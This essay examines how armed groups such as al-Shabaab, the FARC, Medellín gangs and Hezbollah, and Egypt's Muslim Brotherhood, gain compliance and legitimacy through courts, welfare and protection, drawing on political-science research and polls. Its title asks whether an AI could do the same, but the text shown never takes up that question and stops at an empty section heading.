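# How armed groups gain authority by providing services, and whether an AI could do the same

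## What it means for an armed group to govern

In many parts of the world, non-state armed groups make and enforce rules for the civilians who live around them. Rebel movements, militias, mafias and street gangs forbid theft, settle quarrels over land and debt, collect taxes, and in some places run schools and clinics. Political scientists call this rebel governance when the group is fighting the state, and criminal governance when a criminal organisation imposes the rules. The term "armed governor" covers both kinds of group. *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* (Lessing 2020) estimates that tens if not hundreds of millions of people live under criminal governance alone.

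Running a court is one of the most common ways armed groups govern. A resident of Mogadishu, the Somali capital, took a land dispute to al-Shabaab, the al-Qaeda-linked insurgent group at war with the Somali government. He waited three weeks for an appointment, then travelled to a makeshift sharia court on the bank of the Shabelle River, about 35 km from the city. Kaab TV's *Evictions and Corruption Drive Mogadishu Residents Into Al-Shabaab's Parallel Court System* withholds his name and calls him Client Number 256, because he was the 256th person to bring a case there. People who had used the court told Kaab TV that it draws 160 to 200 visitors a month, who come about divorces, unpaid debts and inheritances as well as land.

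Some of these litigants take a risk by going to al-Shabaab's courts. Somalia's chief justice has threatened action against them, and the authorities arrested three people on suspicion of going, according to Garowe Online's *Somalia: People warned against seeking justice in Al-Shabaab courts*. The chief justice complained that al-Shabaab's clients had already lost in Mogadishu, which may well be true of many. But cost and corruption also give people reason to avoid the state's courts. *No Justice, No Peace*, in the Harvard International Review, describes a former public servant named Hussein who spent nearly $27,000 on a land case in a corrupt judicial system and lost.

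### What counts as governing

*New Directions in Rebel Governance Research* (Loyle, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) divides governance into three components: making rules, enforcing them, and providing goods and services. Al-Shabaab's courts combine all three, since they apply a body of law, get their rulings obeyed, and offer a hearing to people who want one. *For new Somalia government, al-Shabab a threat to authority* (Rodney Muhumuza, Associated Press, 2022) describes how an unknown caller summoned a Somali police officer, Khadar, to a town outside Mogadishu. Four men there asked him why he was keeping his brothers from their share of their father's land, and after an hour and a half they told him to divide it. Khadar did so, although al-Shabaab was still killing his police colleagues.

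Armed groups provide many kinds of services. Loyle and colleagues list scholarships from the New People's Army in the Philippines, a literacy campaign in which the Eritrean People's Liberation Front taught more than 33,000 women to read, and travelling judges whom Nepal's Maoists sent to villages to hear domestic violence cases. An armed group does not have to pay for the services it provides. Colombian guerrillas have steered state money and services towards their own supporters, which scholars in Colombia call armed clientelism. Taxing, steering, blocking or taking credit for humanitarian aid from foreign donors is called aid capture.

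In Lessing's view, a group governs only if it imposes rules beyond a demand for payment. A gang that only extorts money therefore does not govern, and a group that gave things away without imposing rules would be closer to a philanthropist than a ruler. He suspects that few criminal groups sit at either extreme.

Most studies of rebels have treated physical control of land as a precondition for governing, but Loyle and colleagues think this is too strict. The travelling courts in Nepal support their view, since a court that moves from village to village needs neither a building nor firm control of the land. Some of their other examples stretch the meaning of governing. The leader of the Free Aceh Movement ran a self-styled government in exile from Sweden during almost all of its war against Indonesia, but a government in exile can issue statements far more easily than it can settle a boundary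 dispute between two farms.

### Why people go along with it

Compliance means doing what a ruler demands, for whatever reason, as Khadar did. In *It takes three to tango*, Wolfgang Minatti (2026) names three ways armed groups gain civilian support: coercion, material benefits and legitimacy. Under coercion, people comply because they expect punishment for refusing. Material benefits give them something in return for complying, such as a working court or a safe street. Legitimacy is the belief among the governed that a ruler's authority is proper, as distinct from fear or gain.

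Dependence, which is easy to confuse with these terms, means relying on a provider for something vital that is hard to get elsewhere. It falls somewhere between benefit and coercion, because the person receives a real benefit but also faces a real threat of losing it. Dependence may or may not come with any legitimacy, and a dependent person may loathe the provider.

An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone why people comply. Businesses in Medellín, Colombia, pay neighbourhood gangs a protection fee that locals call the *vacuna*, or vaccine. Survey workers told Lessing that owners in one community were fairly well disposed to paying it, while those in a community they had visited earlier also paid but vented their frustration at high fees and poor protection. Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 118 gang leaders and members in the city and surveyed nearly 7,000 residents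 and businesses. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of their work, collecting the fees involves coercion, but many people who pay say they value the services.

Silence is just as ambiguous. Many gangs forbid residents to talk to the police, a ban often called by its Italian name, omertà. A resident who keeps quiet may fear a beating. She may also find the gang more useful than the police. One Medellín resident quoted in Lessing's appendix explained that the police take hours to come about a stolen motorcycle, if they come at all, whereas the gang members "are right there". Or she may believe that informing on neighbours is wrong.

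One person can also obey for several reasons at once. In the Independent's version of the Associated Press story, a man named Abdi paid al-Shabaab a fine of $1,123 but still thought well of it, because its committee later examined his land papers, found them authentic and ruled for him against a neighbour. He added that the public "would rally behind al-Shabab if they stopped killing people". His account shows fear, advantage and some approval, and it is hard to tell how much of his obedience each one explains.

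The mix of reasons matters because they take different things to sustain. Coercion requires people to watch and punish, and benefits have to keep coming. Minatti argues that legitimacy is the most stable of the three, since the other two falter once a group's capacity declines. In his fieldwork, he compared two communities in the Colombian region of Sumapaz, under the pseudonyms Buenavista and Santa Rosa. Both had a communist tradition and a history of peasant organising. In the early 1990s both lived under the same units of the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), then the country's largest guerrilla group, and many people in each regarded the rebels as legitimate. By 2004 the army had gained the upper hand in the area, which left the FARC with much less power to punish or provide. Yet in 2010 large parts of Buenavista still thought the FARC's cause just, while many in Santa Rosa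 no longer did. Left-wing parties took 86% of the vote in Buenavista that year and 28% in Santa Rosa, where a party sympathetic to the FARC had won 68% in 1990.

Minatti attributes the difference to the army, whose repression in Buenavista made the FARC's claim to be defending peasants believable there, even after the rebels had killed community leaders in neighbouring villages. If he is right, a ruler's legitimacy can depend on its enemy's conduct as well as its own services. The evidence is weak in places. It relies on 43 interviews, mostly with community leaders and about events ten to thirty years old, and a vote for the left is a rough measure of approval of an armed group.

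Legitimacy under armed rule is generally hard to measure, because the people with the most to complain about may be the most afraid to speak. One solution is to look at what people do when defiance carries little risk. Residents of Rio de Janeiro can report gangs on anonymous tip lines. Lessing cites research by Nicholas Barnes, which found that they regularly do so to punish bad gang rule, even in neighbourhoods that the city's most powerful drug syndicate dominates. Lessing concludes that almost any governing gang has to keep its subjects minimally satisfied.

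Some armed groups worry less about this than others. Loyle and colleagues point out that rebels who get little from local people, or who care mainly about backing from abroad, may decide that legitimacy is not worth pursuing and spend on surveillance and enforcement instead.

### Rebels and criminals

Loyle and colleagues define rebel groups as organised non-state actors that use violence against their state in pursuit of a political objective. They usually want to take over the state, secede from it or reform it, so a rebel court or tax office competes with the government's. Criminal organisations seldom have these aims. Lessing defines criminal governance broadly, as occurring when a criminal organisation imposes rules or restrictions on behaviour, including that of its own members and other criminals. It is not obvious why such organisations also make rules for civilians, or why drug dealers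 would settle disputes between neighbours.

He regards embeddedness as the main difference between criminal and rebel rule. Gangs govern in pockets that the state surrounds and can generally enter when it chooses, though sometimes with violence. The residents may vote, pay taxes to the government and call the police about matters the gang does not handle. The result is a duopoly of force, in which the state and the armed group both enforce rules and neither removes the other. Sometimes the gang wants the state's services. After a prison gang called Okaida took over a violent neighbourhood in João Pessoa, Brazil, it banned crimes against state social workers so that they would feel safe enough to resume their visits.

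The distinction between rebels and criminals is one of degree. Pablo Escobar, the Medellín drug trafficker, won a seat in Colombia's congress in 1982, and some insurgents gradually come to do little except run illicit businesses. Armed groups also have a reason to want to be seen as rebels, because governments negotiate with rebels far more readily than with criminals. For this reason, a Colombian trafficking group of former paramilitaries prefers a political-sounding name, the Gaitanista Self-Defence Forces.

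### Types of armed rule

The same group can rule neighbouring places differently. *Rebelocracy* (Arjona, 2016) describes two Colombian villages, Librea and Zama, less than 2 km apart in an area that the FARC controlled for about twelve years. In Librea, the guerrillas decided what shops could sell, when people had to be home, who got what in a divorce and who had to leave for good. "They were the ones who ruled here, not the state," a local leader told Arjona. In Zama, people obeyed the FARC on some points, such as not talking to the army, but the peasant leaders kept judging disputes and running meetings, and they held off the guerrillas' attempts to control more.

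Arjona sorts such situations first by whether the armed group and the residents both accept obligations, so that each knows roughly what to expect of the other. Where they do, she then sorts by how much of local life the group regulates.

- **Disorder** is a situation with no stable rules between armed group and civilians. Her examples are the factions that fought in Sierra Leone and Liberia. Groups that usually govern can also produce disorder while they are seizing a place or defending it.
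- **Aliocracy**, "the rule of others", is minimal armed rule. The group deals with security and collects its contributions, and leaves most local affairs to somebody else. Renamo, the rebel movement in Mozambique, let traditional chiefs rule in most of the territory it occupied, provided that they supplied it with food. Zama is another case.
- **Rebelocracy** is armed rule that reaches broadly into civilian life, as in Librea. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka ran courts with their own legal code, a police force, schools, a health system and a bank. Despite the name, the category includes paramilitaries who fight against rebels.

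Disorder is less common in war zones than people often assume. Arjona's *Wartime Institutions* (2014) reconstructs the histories of 71 Colombian communities and the 11 armed groups present in them between 1970 and 2012. Each observation covers one group in one community in one year. Civilians knew what rules they had to follow in 80% of observations, and the armed group was among those in charge in about 55%. When neighbours disputed a land border, about half of the communities usually turned to the guerrillas or paramilitaries, and about 40% to the mayor or the police.

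She also tested whether rebelocracy and aliocracy are distinct types or two ends of a continuum. Using indexes of a group's involvement in public goods, the economy, justice, politics and private conduct, she sorted the cases into two clusters with k-means. Groups that intervened heavily in one domain tended to do so in the others. That correlation is informative, but the two clusters are weaker evidence because k-means produces as many clusters as the researcher requests.

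Lessing's scheme for criminal groups is closer to a checklist. He grades each activity separately, from low to high, under the headings of policing, justice, taxation and spending, market regulation, and politics. Part of the scheme follows.

| Activity | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Gang announces a ban but enforces it weakly | Residents feel that their property is secure | Ban extends to nearby areas; gang guards local firms |
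| Contact with police | Gang enforces its ban weakly | Residents rarely go to the police | Residents must help to hide gang members during raids |
| Disputes | Gang hears only major or gang-related cases, arbitrarily | Gang hears community cases by a settled process | Several jurors sit, with precedents and appeals |
| Taxes | Demands are unpredictable | Payments follow a schedule, or a fee buys a service | Gang gives receipts; both sides know what the money buys |
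| Public goods | Gang settles matters such as where rubbish goes | Gang cleans streets and prunes trees | Gang builds infrastructure and gives welfare |

Lessing leaves open whether the rows vary together, as Arjona's domains did in Colombia. He has reason to be cautious, because a gang's strength is a poor guide to how much it governs. In Manaus, Brazil, the Família do Norte prison gang had unquestioned command of one neighbourhood, but residents said it stepped in only for very serious fights or for people in the drug trade. Everyone else settled disputes themselves or went to the police.

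Other scholars classify criminal groups by their relation to the state, and Lessing distinguishes three cooperative arrangements in their work. Under integration, the group penetrates the state deeply enough to use its resources. Under state-sponsored protection, officials tolerate the group in return for a share of its illegal income. In an alliance, officials rely on the group's force against a third party. Lessing adds symbiosis, in which each side benefits from what the other does without necessarily intending to cooperate. For example, gangs that keep order in overcrowded prisons make it easier for a government to keep imprisoning people, and mass imprisonment supplies the gangs with recruits.

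### Three explanations

These classifications describe armed rule but do not explain how it takes hold. There are three main views on that question. The first is that people who receive services such as clinics, schools or fair judgments from a group come to trust and support it. The second treats protection as a business. The seller may be a mafia offering private protection, which means security and the enforcement of deals by a non-state supplier of force. It may also be what the economist Mancur Olson called a stationary bandit, a plunderer who settles, taxes regularly and so gains from his subjects' output. The third view is that control comes first and civilians bargain within it. The terms they get depend on the strength of their own institutions and on the group's time horizon, which is how far ahead it expects to hold the place and so how much it values future gains.

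## The view that services earn loyalty: Hezbollah in Lebanon

Hezbollah is a Lebanese political party with its own army and hospitals. Iran's Revolutionary Guards founded it in 1982, during Israel's occupation of southern Lebanon. It set out to fight the occupation and organise the country's Shia Muslims, whom Sunni and Christian elites had long neglected.

People who believe that services earn loyalty often point to Hezbollah. On their account, the state left the Shia without decent clinics, schools or jobs, and Hezbollah supplied them. Grateful families then voted for its candidates, let their sons join, kept quiet about its fighters and objected when anybody tried to take its weapons. Chatham House's *Any Israeli occupation of southern Lebanon will work to Hezbollah’s advantage* (2026) makes a version of this argument, observing that people in Shia areas still tend to turn to Hezbollah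 rather than the government for everyday needs. Brookings' *Lebanon between war and statehood* (2026) recommends that the state provide the services itself to reduce Hezbollah's influence. Both policy institutes are arguing for ways to weaken the group, and both assume more than they show that the services caused the loyalty.

Economists who study terrorist organisations argue that welfare discourages defection. A fighter whose children attend the group's school and whose mother uses its clinic has a lot to lose by informing on it, whether or not he feels grateful. Cammett and Issar summarise and criticise this argument in *Bricks and Mortar Clientelism*.

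### How the network works

Hezbollah had plenty of room to provide services. In 2006, according to Cammett and Issar, the government ran only about 5 of Lebanon's 160 hospitals and about a tenth of its registered clinics. Religious charities had provided welfare since Ottoman times, and militias began providing it too during the civil war of 1975 to 1990.

Hezbollah opened its first medical centres in the mid-1980s, around Baalbek in the east and Nabatieh in the south, and soon moved into the southern suburbs of Beirut. It set up most of its institutions after the civil war. By 2010 it was running 24 clinics, 26 schools and four hospitals. A construction arm, Jihad al-Bina, handled public works, and an agency, al-Emdad, looked after extremely poor families. The written rules of some programmes gave priority to fighters and the families of "martyrs". Smaller acts also got the group noticed.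 Flanigan and Abdel-Samad mention the help it gave to people trapped in their homes by a snowstorm in the Bekaa valley in 1992.

Al-Qard al-Hassan, a lender linked to Hezbollah, makes small, interest-free loans. A borrower leaves valuables, often gold jewellery, at a branch as collateral and can collect them once she has repaid the loan. Until then she has a personal reason to want the lender to survive.

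On 13 October 2026, Hezbollah announced its latest housing scheme, for people who had lost their homes in that year's war with Israel. If a family's flat in the southern suburbs of Beirut is still standing but may be unsafe, a technical assessment first establishes whether anyone can live there. The flat must be the family's main home, and they must not own a second one, according to Naharnet's *Hezbollah announces aid for displaced in Lebanon, despite pressures* (2026). A family that qualifies is due $14,000, of which $8,000 is for furniture and $6,000 for rent. A family outside Beirut gets $4,000 for rent, making $12,000 in all. These rates are the same as in 2024, according to Gebeily and Bassam's *Hezbollah outlines financial aid plan for Lebanese with destroyed homes* (2026). The money arrives in four instalments over a year and does not cover rebuilding.

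### Who gets the benefits

The political scientist Melani Cammett has done much of the research on who receives this kind of help. She and Sukriti Issar mapped 480 clinics, 164 hospitals and 1,393 private schools across Lebanon and compared Hezbollah's institutions with those of the Future Movement, the main Sunni party. The median Hezbollah institution was in an area that was more than 98% Shia, while the median Future Movement institution was in an area that was about 58% Sunni.

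Part of that gap could reflect where people live, since Shia are more likely than Sunnis to live in places where almost everyone shares their sect. To allow for this, Cammett and Issar used an index of how mixed each area is, equal to the chance that two residents picked at random belong to different sects. A village that is 90% Shia and 10% Christian scores 0.18, and an even split between two sects scores 0.5. Holding constant the share of residents who belonged to the provider's own sect, they found that the odds that an institution was Hezbollah's, rather than the Future Movement's, fell by about a third with each rise of 0.1 in the index.

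They attribute this to the two parties wanting different things from the public. The Future Movement needed votes, including votes from other sects in mixed districts. Hezbollah relied more on people who would fight or join a demonstration at short notice, and it concentrated benefits on these committed supporters. For years it paid little attention to a string of Shia villages in the northern district of Jbeil, because it was not concerned with contesting elections there. If need or shared religion had been enough to attract a clinic, those villages should have had one. The addresses are only indirect evidence, because they do not show who uses the services, and the parties say they keep no record of patients' religion.

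Chen and Cammett (2012), in *Informal politics and inequity of access to health care in Lebanon*, used a 2008 household survey to study whether 1,789 adults had received financial help with health costs. They scored each person's political activity using questions about activities such as volunteering, party membership and putting up posters. After adjustment for age, sex, wealth and religiosity, the odds of receiving help were four times as high for the most active people as for the least active. For a woman in her forties, the predicted chance of receiving help was 31% at the bottom of the scale and 58% at the top. Volunteering for a party made a large difference, but just voting made no clear difference.

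This complicates the view that services earn loyalty, because Hezbollah seems to give services to people who are already loyal. Chen and Cammett favour that reading, partly because people who had volunteered in the 2005 election were more likely to report aid in 2008. They concede that people may also have volunteered out of gratitude for earlier help, and both effects may well occur in the same family. A resident of Beirut's southern suburbs said, "People do not ask for services from Hezbollah if they are not supporters".

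In the same survey, 34% of respondents who said they supported Hezbollah had received help with health costs, the same share as in the whole sample. The share was 75% among supporters of Amal, the other main Shia party, and 53% among supporters of the Future Movement. These percentages are rough, since only 121 respondents named Hezbollah and 48 named Amal. The question also covered help from any source, and respondents may not have counted cheap treatment at a Hezbollah clinic as financial aid. Even so, if Hezbollah were simply exchanging money for support, the share among its supporters should have been higher.

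In Good Authority's *How Hezbollah helps (and what it gets out of it)* (2014), Cammett argues that Hezbollah benefits from providing welfare because it gives people a sense of belonging to a community with a guardian, not because of a simple exchange. A permanent clinic does this better than a food parcel because a building shows that the group intends to stay. Services can also impress people who never use them, by suggesting that the group is competent enough to govern. She attributes the quality of Hezbollah's services mainly to its discipline and hierarchy rather than to its staff's devotion, since many other religious charities have devout staff but a poorer reputation.

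She writes that she studied why parties provide services far more systematically than how recipients respond. The election returns she consulted are hard to interpret. Hezbollah's share of the Christian vote rose substantially between 2005 and 2009, after it had given aid to Christian families affected by the 2006 war with Israel. But in 2006 it had also allied itself with the Free Patriotic Movement, a large Christian party, and that alliance is the more likely cause of the increase.

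### Seats, ministries and weapons

Hezbollah also had sources of power that had little to do with gratitude for its services. The Taif agreement, which ended the civil war, required the militias to disarm, but Hezbollah kept its weapons on the grounds that it was fighting the Israeli occupation. It won seats in every national election after the war but declined to join the cabinet until 2005.

Political office lets a party offer more welfare than its own facilities can provide. The Lebanese government runs few hospitals but pays for a lot of treatment. At the time of Chen and Cammett's research, it would officially cover 85% of any citizen's hospital bill, but it was behind on its payments, and some hospitals turned away patients who had neither money nor a voucher from a powerful politician. A party with the right connections could therefore get its supporters treated at public expense and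 take the credit. All the large Lebanese parties did this, and it resembles the armed clientelism of the Colombian guerrillas.

When bargaining failed, Hezbollah could pressure the government from outside. It withdrew its ministers, and in December 2006 it and its allies began a sit-in in central Beirut that lasted seventeen months. In May 2008 its fighters took over part of the capital. Chatham House describes the result as a veto over national politics, backed by a force much stronger than the Lebanese army.

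These strengths reinforced one another. Welfare helped Hezbollah maintain a core of fighters and demonstrators, who gave it weight in negotiations over office, and holding office gave it access to state funds. This makes it difficult to say how much the services protected Hezbollah from disarmament. According to Brookings, the army lacks the capacity to disarm Hezbollah and could split along sectarian lines if it tried. That would be a strong deterrent even if Hezbollah had never provided services.

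### The wars of 2024 and 2026

Two wars have since damaged the network and its finances, which makes it possible to ask what happens to support for Hezbollah when the benefits stop.

Hezbollah began firing into Israel on 8 October 2023, the day after the Palestinian group Hamas attacked the country. In September 2024 Israel killed much of Hezbollah's senior leadership, including Hassan Nasrallah, who had led it for decades. A ceasefire followed in November. The next month Hezbollah announced $77 million in housing aid, which it called "a gift from the Iranian people and Hezbollah". Lebanon's new government insisted that only the state should hold arms.

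On 2 March 2026 Hezbollah entered the regional war in support of Iran. Within weeks, Israeli bombardment and invasion displaced more than a million people, almost a fifth of the population. Israel also attacked branches of the lender al-Qard al-Hassan, as it had in 2024. L'Orient Today (2026), a Lebanese newspaper, counted at least 12 branches destroyed in early March. The lender had said in December that it would reopen 16. Some of those buildings were still standing but no longer in operation.

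For months afterwards, most displaced supporters got little or nothing from Hezbollah. In 2006, by contrast, it handed out large cash payments straight after the war and moved quickly to help rebuild the southern suburbs. It did keep paying its fighters and the families of those killed in combat, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Iran transfers $200 million to Hezbollah despite tightening US sanctions* (2026). These people belonged to the same narrow core that Cammett had found Hezbollah favouring in better times.

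Two people with direct knowledge of the transfer told Reuters that the $200 million reached Hezbollah in September. Intermediaries charged a 20% fee, which one of the sources said was four times the usual rate. Financial firms in Iraq and Dubai that had once moved such funds could no longer be used. Iran has never acknowledged financing Hezbollah. The United States, which is trying to cut off the money, disputed that Iran could afford it. The US Treasury had earlier said that Iran sent the group $1 billion in the first ten months of 2025.

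The first payments went out in the Nabatieh region at the start of November, eight months after the war began. Hezbollah called them an act of "loyalty to the owners of the destroyed homes", according to Naharnet's *Hezbollah begins distributing aid to those displaced by war* (2026). The group may struggle to fund the remaining payments. One of Reuters' sources said about 50,000 priority families would each receive an initial $3,000, which comes to about $150 million. Paying all of them at least $12,000 over the year would cost $600 million, three times the reported transfer.

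Rebuilding is a far larger problem. The two wars damaged or destroyed more than 290,000 homes. The prime minister, Nawaf Salam, has said that the total cost could exceed $27 billion and that the state does not have the means to rebuild the south. Brookings wants foreign donors to put the government visibly in charge of relief and reconstruction, and warns that Iran would use any sanctions relief to help Hezbollah outdo the government. By late 2026, neither side had the money to outdo the other.

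### Did support follow the money?

The parliamentary election due in May 2026 would have been a useful check, but Lebanon postponed it for two years because of the violence. That leaves opinion polls, and their results differ widely.

*Ливанские шииты отворачиваются от Хизбаллы*, a Russian-language article on the Israeli news site IsraelInfo, reports two polls. The Lebanese company Information International conducted the first in May 2026. Statistics Lebanon, a research firm whose household data Cammett and Issar had also used, conducted the second in September, surveying 800 Shia adults. Al-Manar's *الشيعة في لبنان* (2026) reports a third poll, of 1,065 Shia. Al-Manar is Hezbollah's television channel, and the pollster, the Consultative Center for Studies and Documentation, is also affiliated with Hezbollah.

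| Shia opinion on | Information International, May | Statistics Lebanon, September | Consultative Center, published November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah's weapons | 87.5% against disarmament, 7.9% for | 66.4% for handing them to the state, 29.6% for keeping them | 84% say they protect and deter while the threat lasts, 4% want only the state armed |
| Who should decide on war and peace | – | 71.1% say the state alone | 53.5% say Hezbollah alone, 37.6% say both together |
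| The Lebanese army | – | 78.5% trust it | 56% trust it |

IsraelInfo cautions against reading the first two columns as a collapse in support over four months, because different companies asked different questions and some people may not equate handing weapons to the state with disarming Hezbollah. The third column makes a collapse harder to believe, unless the results from Hezbollah's pollster were biased toward Hezbollah. Respondents may also have guessed who was asking and adjusted their answers. Given these doubts, the polls reliably show little except that most Shia trust the army, on which even the two rival polls from the autumn agree.

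Al-Manar concludes from its poll that money did not buy respondents' support for Hezbollah's weapons. The poll took place before Hezbollah had paid or even announced housing money, and about 80% of respondents expected their living conditions to be worse than the year before. Al-Manar has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the Statistics Lebanon poll, which is much less flattering to Hezbollah, also casts doubt on the view that services earn loyalty. In that survey, 59.5% of Shia trusted Hezbollah, while 52% had little or no trust in its social organisations. Only 7.5% wanted Hezbollah to become an organisation devoted to social work. If the charities were the basis of the movement's popularity, they should be at least as popular as the movement.

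A defender of the loyalty view could reply that forty years of clinics and schools create an attachment that outlasts a few missed payments. That is plausible, and it fits Cammett's idea of a community guardian better than the idea that Hezbollah buys support. It also makes the view hard to test over only two years.

Fear is another possible reason that support has held. Israel has razed villages and occupied land in southern Lebanon, and Syria now has a Sunni-led government whose leaders Hezbollah fought in the Syrian civil war. Many Shia may want an armed group on their side, whatever they think of Hezbollah's charities. In the Al-Manar poll, 62.3% named ending the Israeli occupation as the most important issue. Minatti similarly attributed the FARC's lasting support in Buenavista to the army's repression.

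The complaints against Hezbollah are also largely about security. Ya Libnan's *Lebanon witnessing an escalation of criticism of Hezbollah within the Shiite community* (2026), which summarises a magazine report, describes growing anger at the party for dragging Lebanon into regional wars that harmed its own community. Residents of Tyre and Nabatieh, two large Shia cities, publicly called for an end to armed groups. In the Statistics Lebanon poll, 67.4% said that Hezbollah had either failed to achieve its war aims or achieved only some of them, with losses that were too great. Slow housing aid has probably made the resentment worse, but people need that aid because the war destroyed their homes.

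Protection is also a service, and on this evidence it matters more to Hezbollah's standing than money for furniture does. Brookings implicitly accepts this in its plan for winning over the Shia. The plan begins with services and jobs, but it also requires persuading them that they would be safe from Israel and Syria without Hezbollah's weapons, which a better-funded health ministry could not do.

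## Charity as proof of competence: Islamist movements in Egypt and Gaza

Hezbollah's welfare goes largely to people who already support it, but Cammett remarks that services can also impress people who never use them, which suggests how welfare might win over others. If a movement's clinics are known to be clean and free of bribery, voters may conclude that the people who run them could be trusted with a ministry.

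Political scientists have tested this idea on two related Islamist movements. The Muslim Brotherhood, which began in Egypt in 1928, ran hospitals there for decades under governments that distrusted it. Hamas, an offshoot of the Brotherhood's Palestinian branch, ran charities in Gaza and the West Bank long before it governed. The Egyptian hospitals imposed no rules on their neighbours, so they were not a case of armed governance. This makes them a useful comparison, because any support they produced cannot be explained by fear of the provider.

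### Hospitals for people who could pay

A Brotherhood leader, Ahmed al-Malt, founded the Islamic Medical Association in 1977. By 2013 it had 22 hospitals and seven specialised centres, according to political scientist Steven Brooke's *The Muslim Brotherhood's social outreach after the Egyptian coup* (2015). Brooke had earlier toured several of the hospitals for MERIP's *Doctors and Brothers* (2014). The association employed about 10,000 people, and most of its doctors also worked in government or university hospitals. In the financial year 2010–11 it treated around 1.5 million patients, of whom only about 4% were classed as poor.

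The founders intended to serve the middle class from the start. Abd al-Munim Abu al-Futouh, one of the association's early doctors, told Brooke that Egypt then had a deteriorating government health system and a private one for the rich. A judge or a newly qualified doctor could not afford the private hospitals and felt humiliated in the public ones. The association offered such people decent care at a moderate price. Its flagship hospital in Cairo also sold "hotel-level services" to wealthy patients, whose fees helped pay for the treatment of poorer ones.

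The association also kept politics out of the wards, at least under Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's president until 2011, and once reprimanded a hospital director for campaigning at work. Brooke argues that this restraint was politically valuable, according to Reading Religion's review of his book *Winning Hearts and Votes*. Middle-class Egyptians depended less on state handouts than the poor did, so they were freer to vote for the opposition, and many found vote-buying distasteful. Running a hospital well without campaigning in it was better evidence of good character than handing out free sugar. The Brotherhood's candidates were often leaders or associates of these hospitals, so voters could easily connect the two.

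### Brooke's experiment

Brooke tested this argument with a telephone survey in May 2014, reported in *From Medicine to Mobilization* (2017). Interviewers gave 1,245 randomly selected Egyptians factual information about the Brotherhood's medical work. Another 1,238 heard about the Ministry of Health instead. Both groups rated how likely they would be, from 0 (very unlikely) to 3 (very likely), to vote for Brotherhood candidates if the movement took part in the next parliamentary election.

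The average answer was 0.45 in the Ministry of Health group and 0.55 in the Brotherhood group, according to the appendix to *From Medicine to Mobilization* (2016). The difference is statistically significant but small, and both averages are close to "very unlikely". The scores were low partly because respondents had good reason to hide any sympathy for the Brotherhood. The army had overthrown President Mohammed Morsi, a Brotherhood member, the previous July, and the new government had killed more than 1,000 protesters at one Cairo square. Brooke therefore relies on the gap between the averages and puts little weight on the averages themselves.

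Brooke found that the information clearly affected better-off respondents but had no significant effect on voting intentions among the poor. This fits his view that the hospitals appealed to the middle class, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in a smaller one do not show that the two groups differ.

Brooke argues that the information worked because people credit the politicians with the doctors' compassion and professionalism. Respondents rated how honest, capable and approachable Brotherhood candidates were on another scale from 0 to 3, and hearing about the medical services raised the average rating from 0.68 to 0.82. He then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the information's effect passed through these ratings. Among people already hostile to the Brotherhood, about 0.07 of a total effect of 0.10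 did, although the total effect in this small group was statistically uncertain.

Brooke's mediation analysis requires a strong assumption because he could randomly assign the information but not the ratings. Respondents who warmed to the Brotherhood for an unrelated reason might have both praised its candidates and become readier to vote for them. Brooke calculated that such a hidden influence would eliminate the result in the full sample only if the unexplained parts of the ratings and the voting intentions had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 is a perfect correlation. That is a fairly demanding threshold, but it does not rule out a hidden influence.

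His evidence from a real election is less conclusive. In the second round of the 2012 presidential election, Morsi did better in the parts of Cairo that had the association's facilities. But the association chose where to open hospitals, and it may have preferred areas where the Brotherhood already had supporters.

### Masoud's objection

Tarek Masoud, a political scientist at Harvard, doubts that welfare won the Brotherhood many votes. According to a Cairo Review article on his book *Counting Islam*, there is little detailed evidence that the group's services were more than modest, and his research suggests that people who received Islamic charity did not necessarily vote for the Brotherhood. Under Mubarak, turnout was low and many poor people traded their votes for favours from the ruling party. The Brotherhood won seats by mobilising a small number of middle-class supporters who could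 do without those favours and vote in protest. *The Islamist vs the Islamic in Welfare Outreach* (2012) adds that security restrictions and internal divisions had weakened the Islamists' welfare work in the decade before the 2011 uprising.

Masoud and Brooke disagree less than they seem to. Both think the Brotherhood's core voters were middle class, and if services work as advertising, they can win votes from people who don't use them. The Cairo Review points out that Masoud does not fully explain why protest voters picked the Brotherhood. A reputation for running good hospitals could be part of the reason.

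In the Project on Middle East Political Science's *Why Do Islamists Provide Services, and What Do Those Services Do?* (2014), Masoud asks why the Brotherhood's rivals didn't provide services too if services win votes, since any party can hand out cooking oil and sugar. He doubts that the Brotherhood's strict discipline is the explanation, because Egypt's communists were also disciplined and remained marginal. Part of the answer may be the difference between permanent clinics and food parcels, which Brooke and Cammett both stress, according to Good Authority. A rival could buy sugar within a week, but the Brotherhood had spent more than thirty years building its hospitals. This explains why new parties could not catch up before the 2011 elections, but not why older secular parties had never started building their own.

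In *Arabs Want Redistribution, So Why Don't They Vote Left?* (2013), Masoud argues that Islamist candidates had more chances than the left to persuade Egyptians that they shared voters' economic views, because religious associations reached far more people than trade unions did. *Poverty and Divine Rewards*, by Grewal, Jamal and colleagues, suggests instead that people in hardship may vote for Islamists because they expect God to reward them for it. This theory predicts that Islamists will appeal especially to people under economic strain, whereas Brooke's experiment found its clearest effect among the better off.

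### The state takes over the hospitals

Goodwill did little to protect the hospitals. In 2010, under Mubarak, workers from the Cairo governorate attacked the association's flagship hospital with picks and sledgehammers, supposedly over building violations, and wrecked two floors before lawyers stopped them. In December 2013, after the coup, the new government froze the association's bank accounts. The association published a front-page appeal in a national newspaper in the name of two million patients, and dialysis patients demonstrated outside a ministry. MERIP concluded at the time that the association was "too big to fail" because the state needed its hospitals.

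The state needed the hospitals, but it could run them without the Brotherhood. In early 2015 it seized property worth about 300 million Egyptian pounds, then roughly $39 million, and replaced the managers while promising to keep every hospital open. It appointed Ali Gomaa as the association's new chairman, and one patient complained that "the wolf now guards the sheep." Gomaa, a former Grand Mufti, had urged soldiers and police to shoot pro-Morsi protesters "in the heart".

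The association had always registered with the authorities and obeyed their rules, which Brooke argues gave the government a ready-made list of what to seize. For a while, the Brotherhood's schools were harder to take over than the hospitals, despite public gratitude for the hospitals. This was partly because many of the schools belonged to individuals, who could challenge the seizures in court as an attack on private property.

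### From a community centre to an election victory

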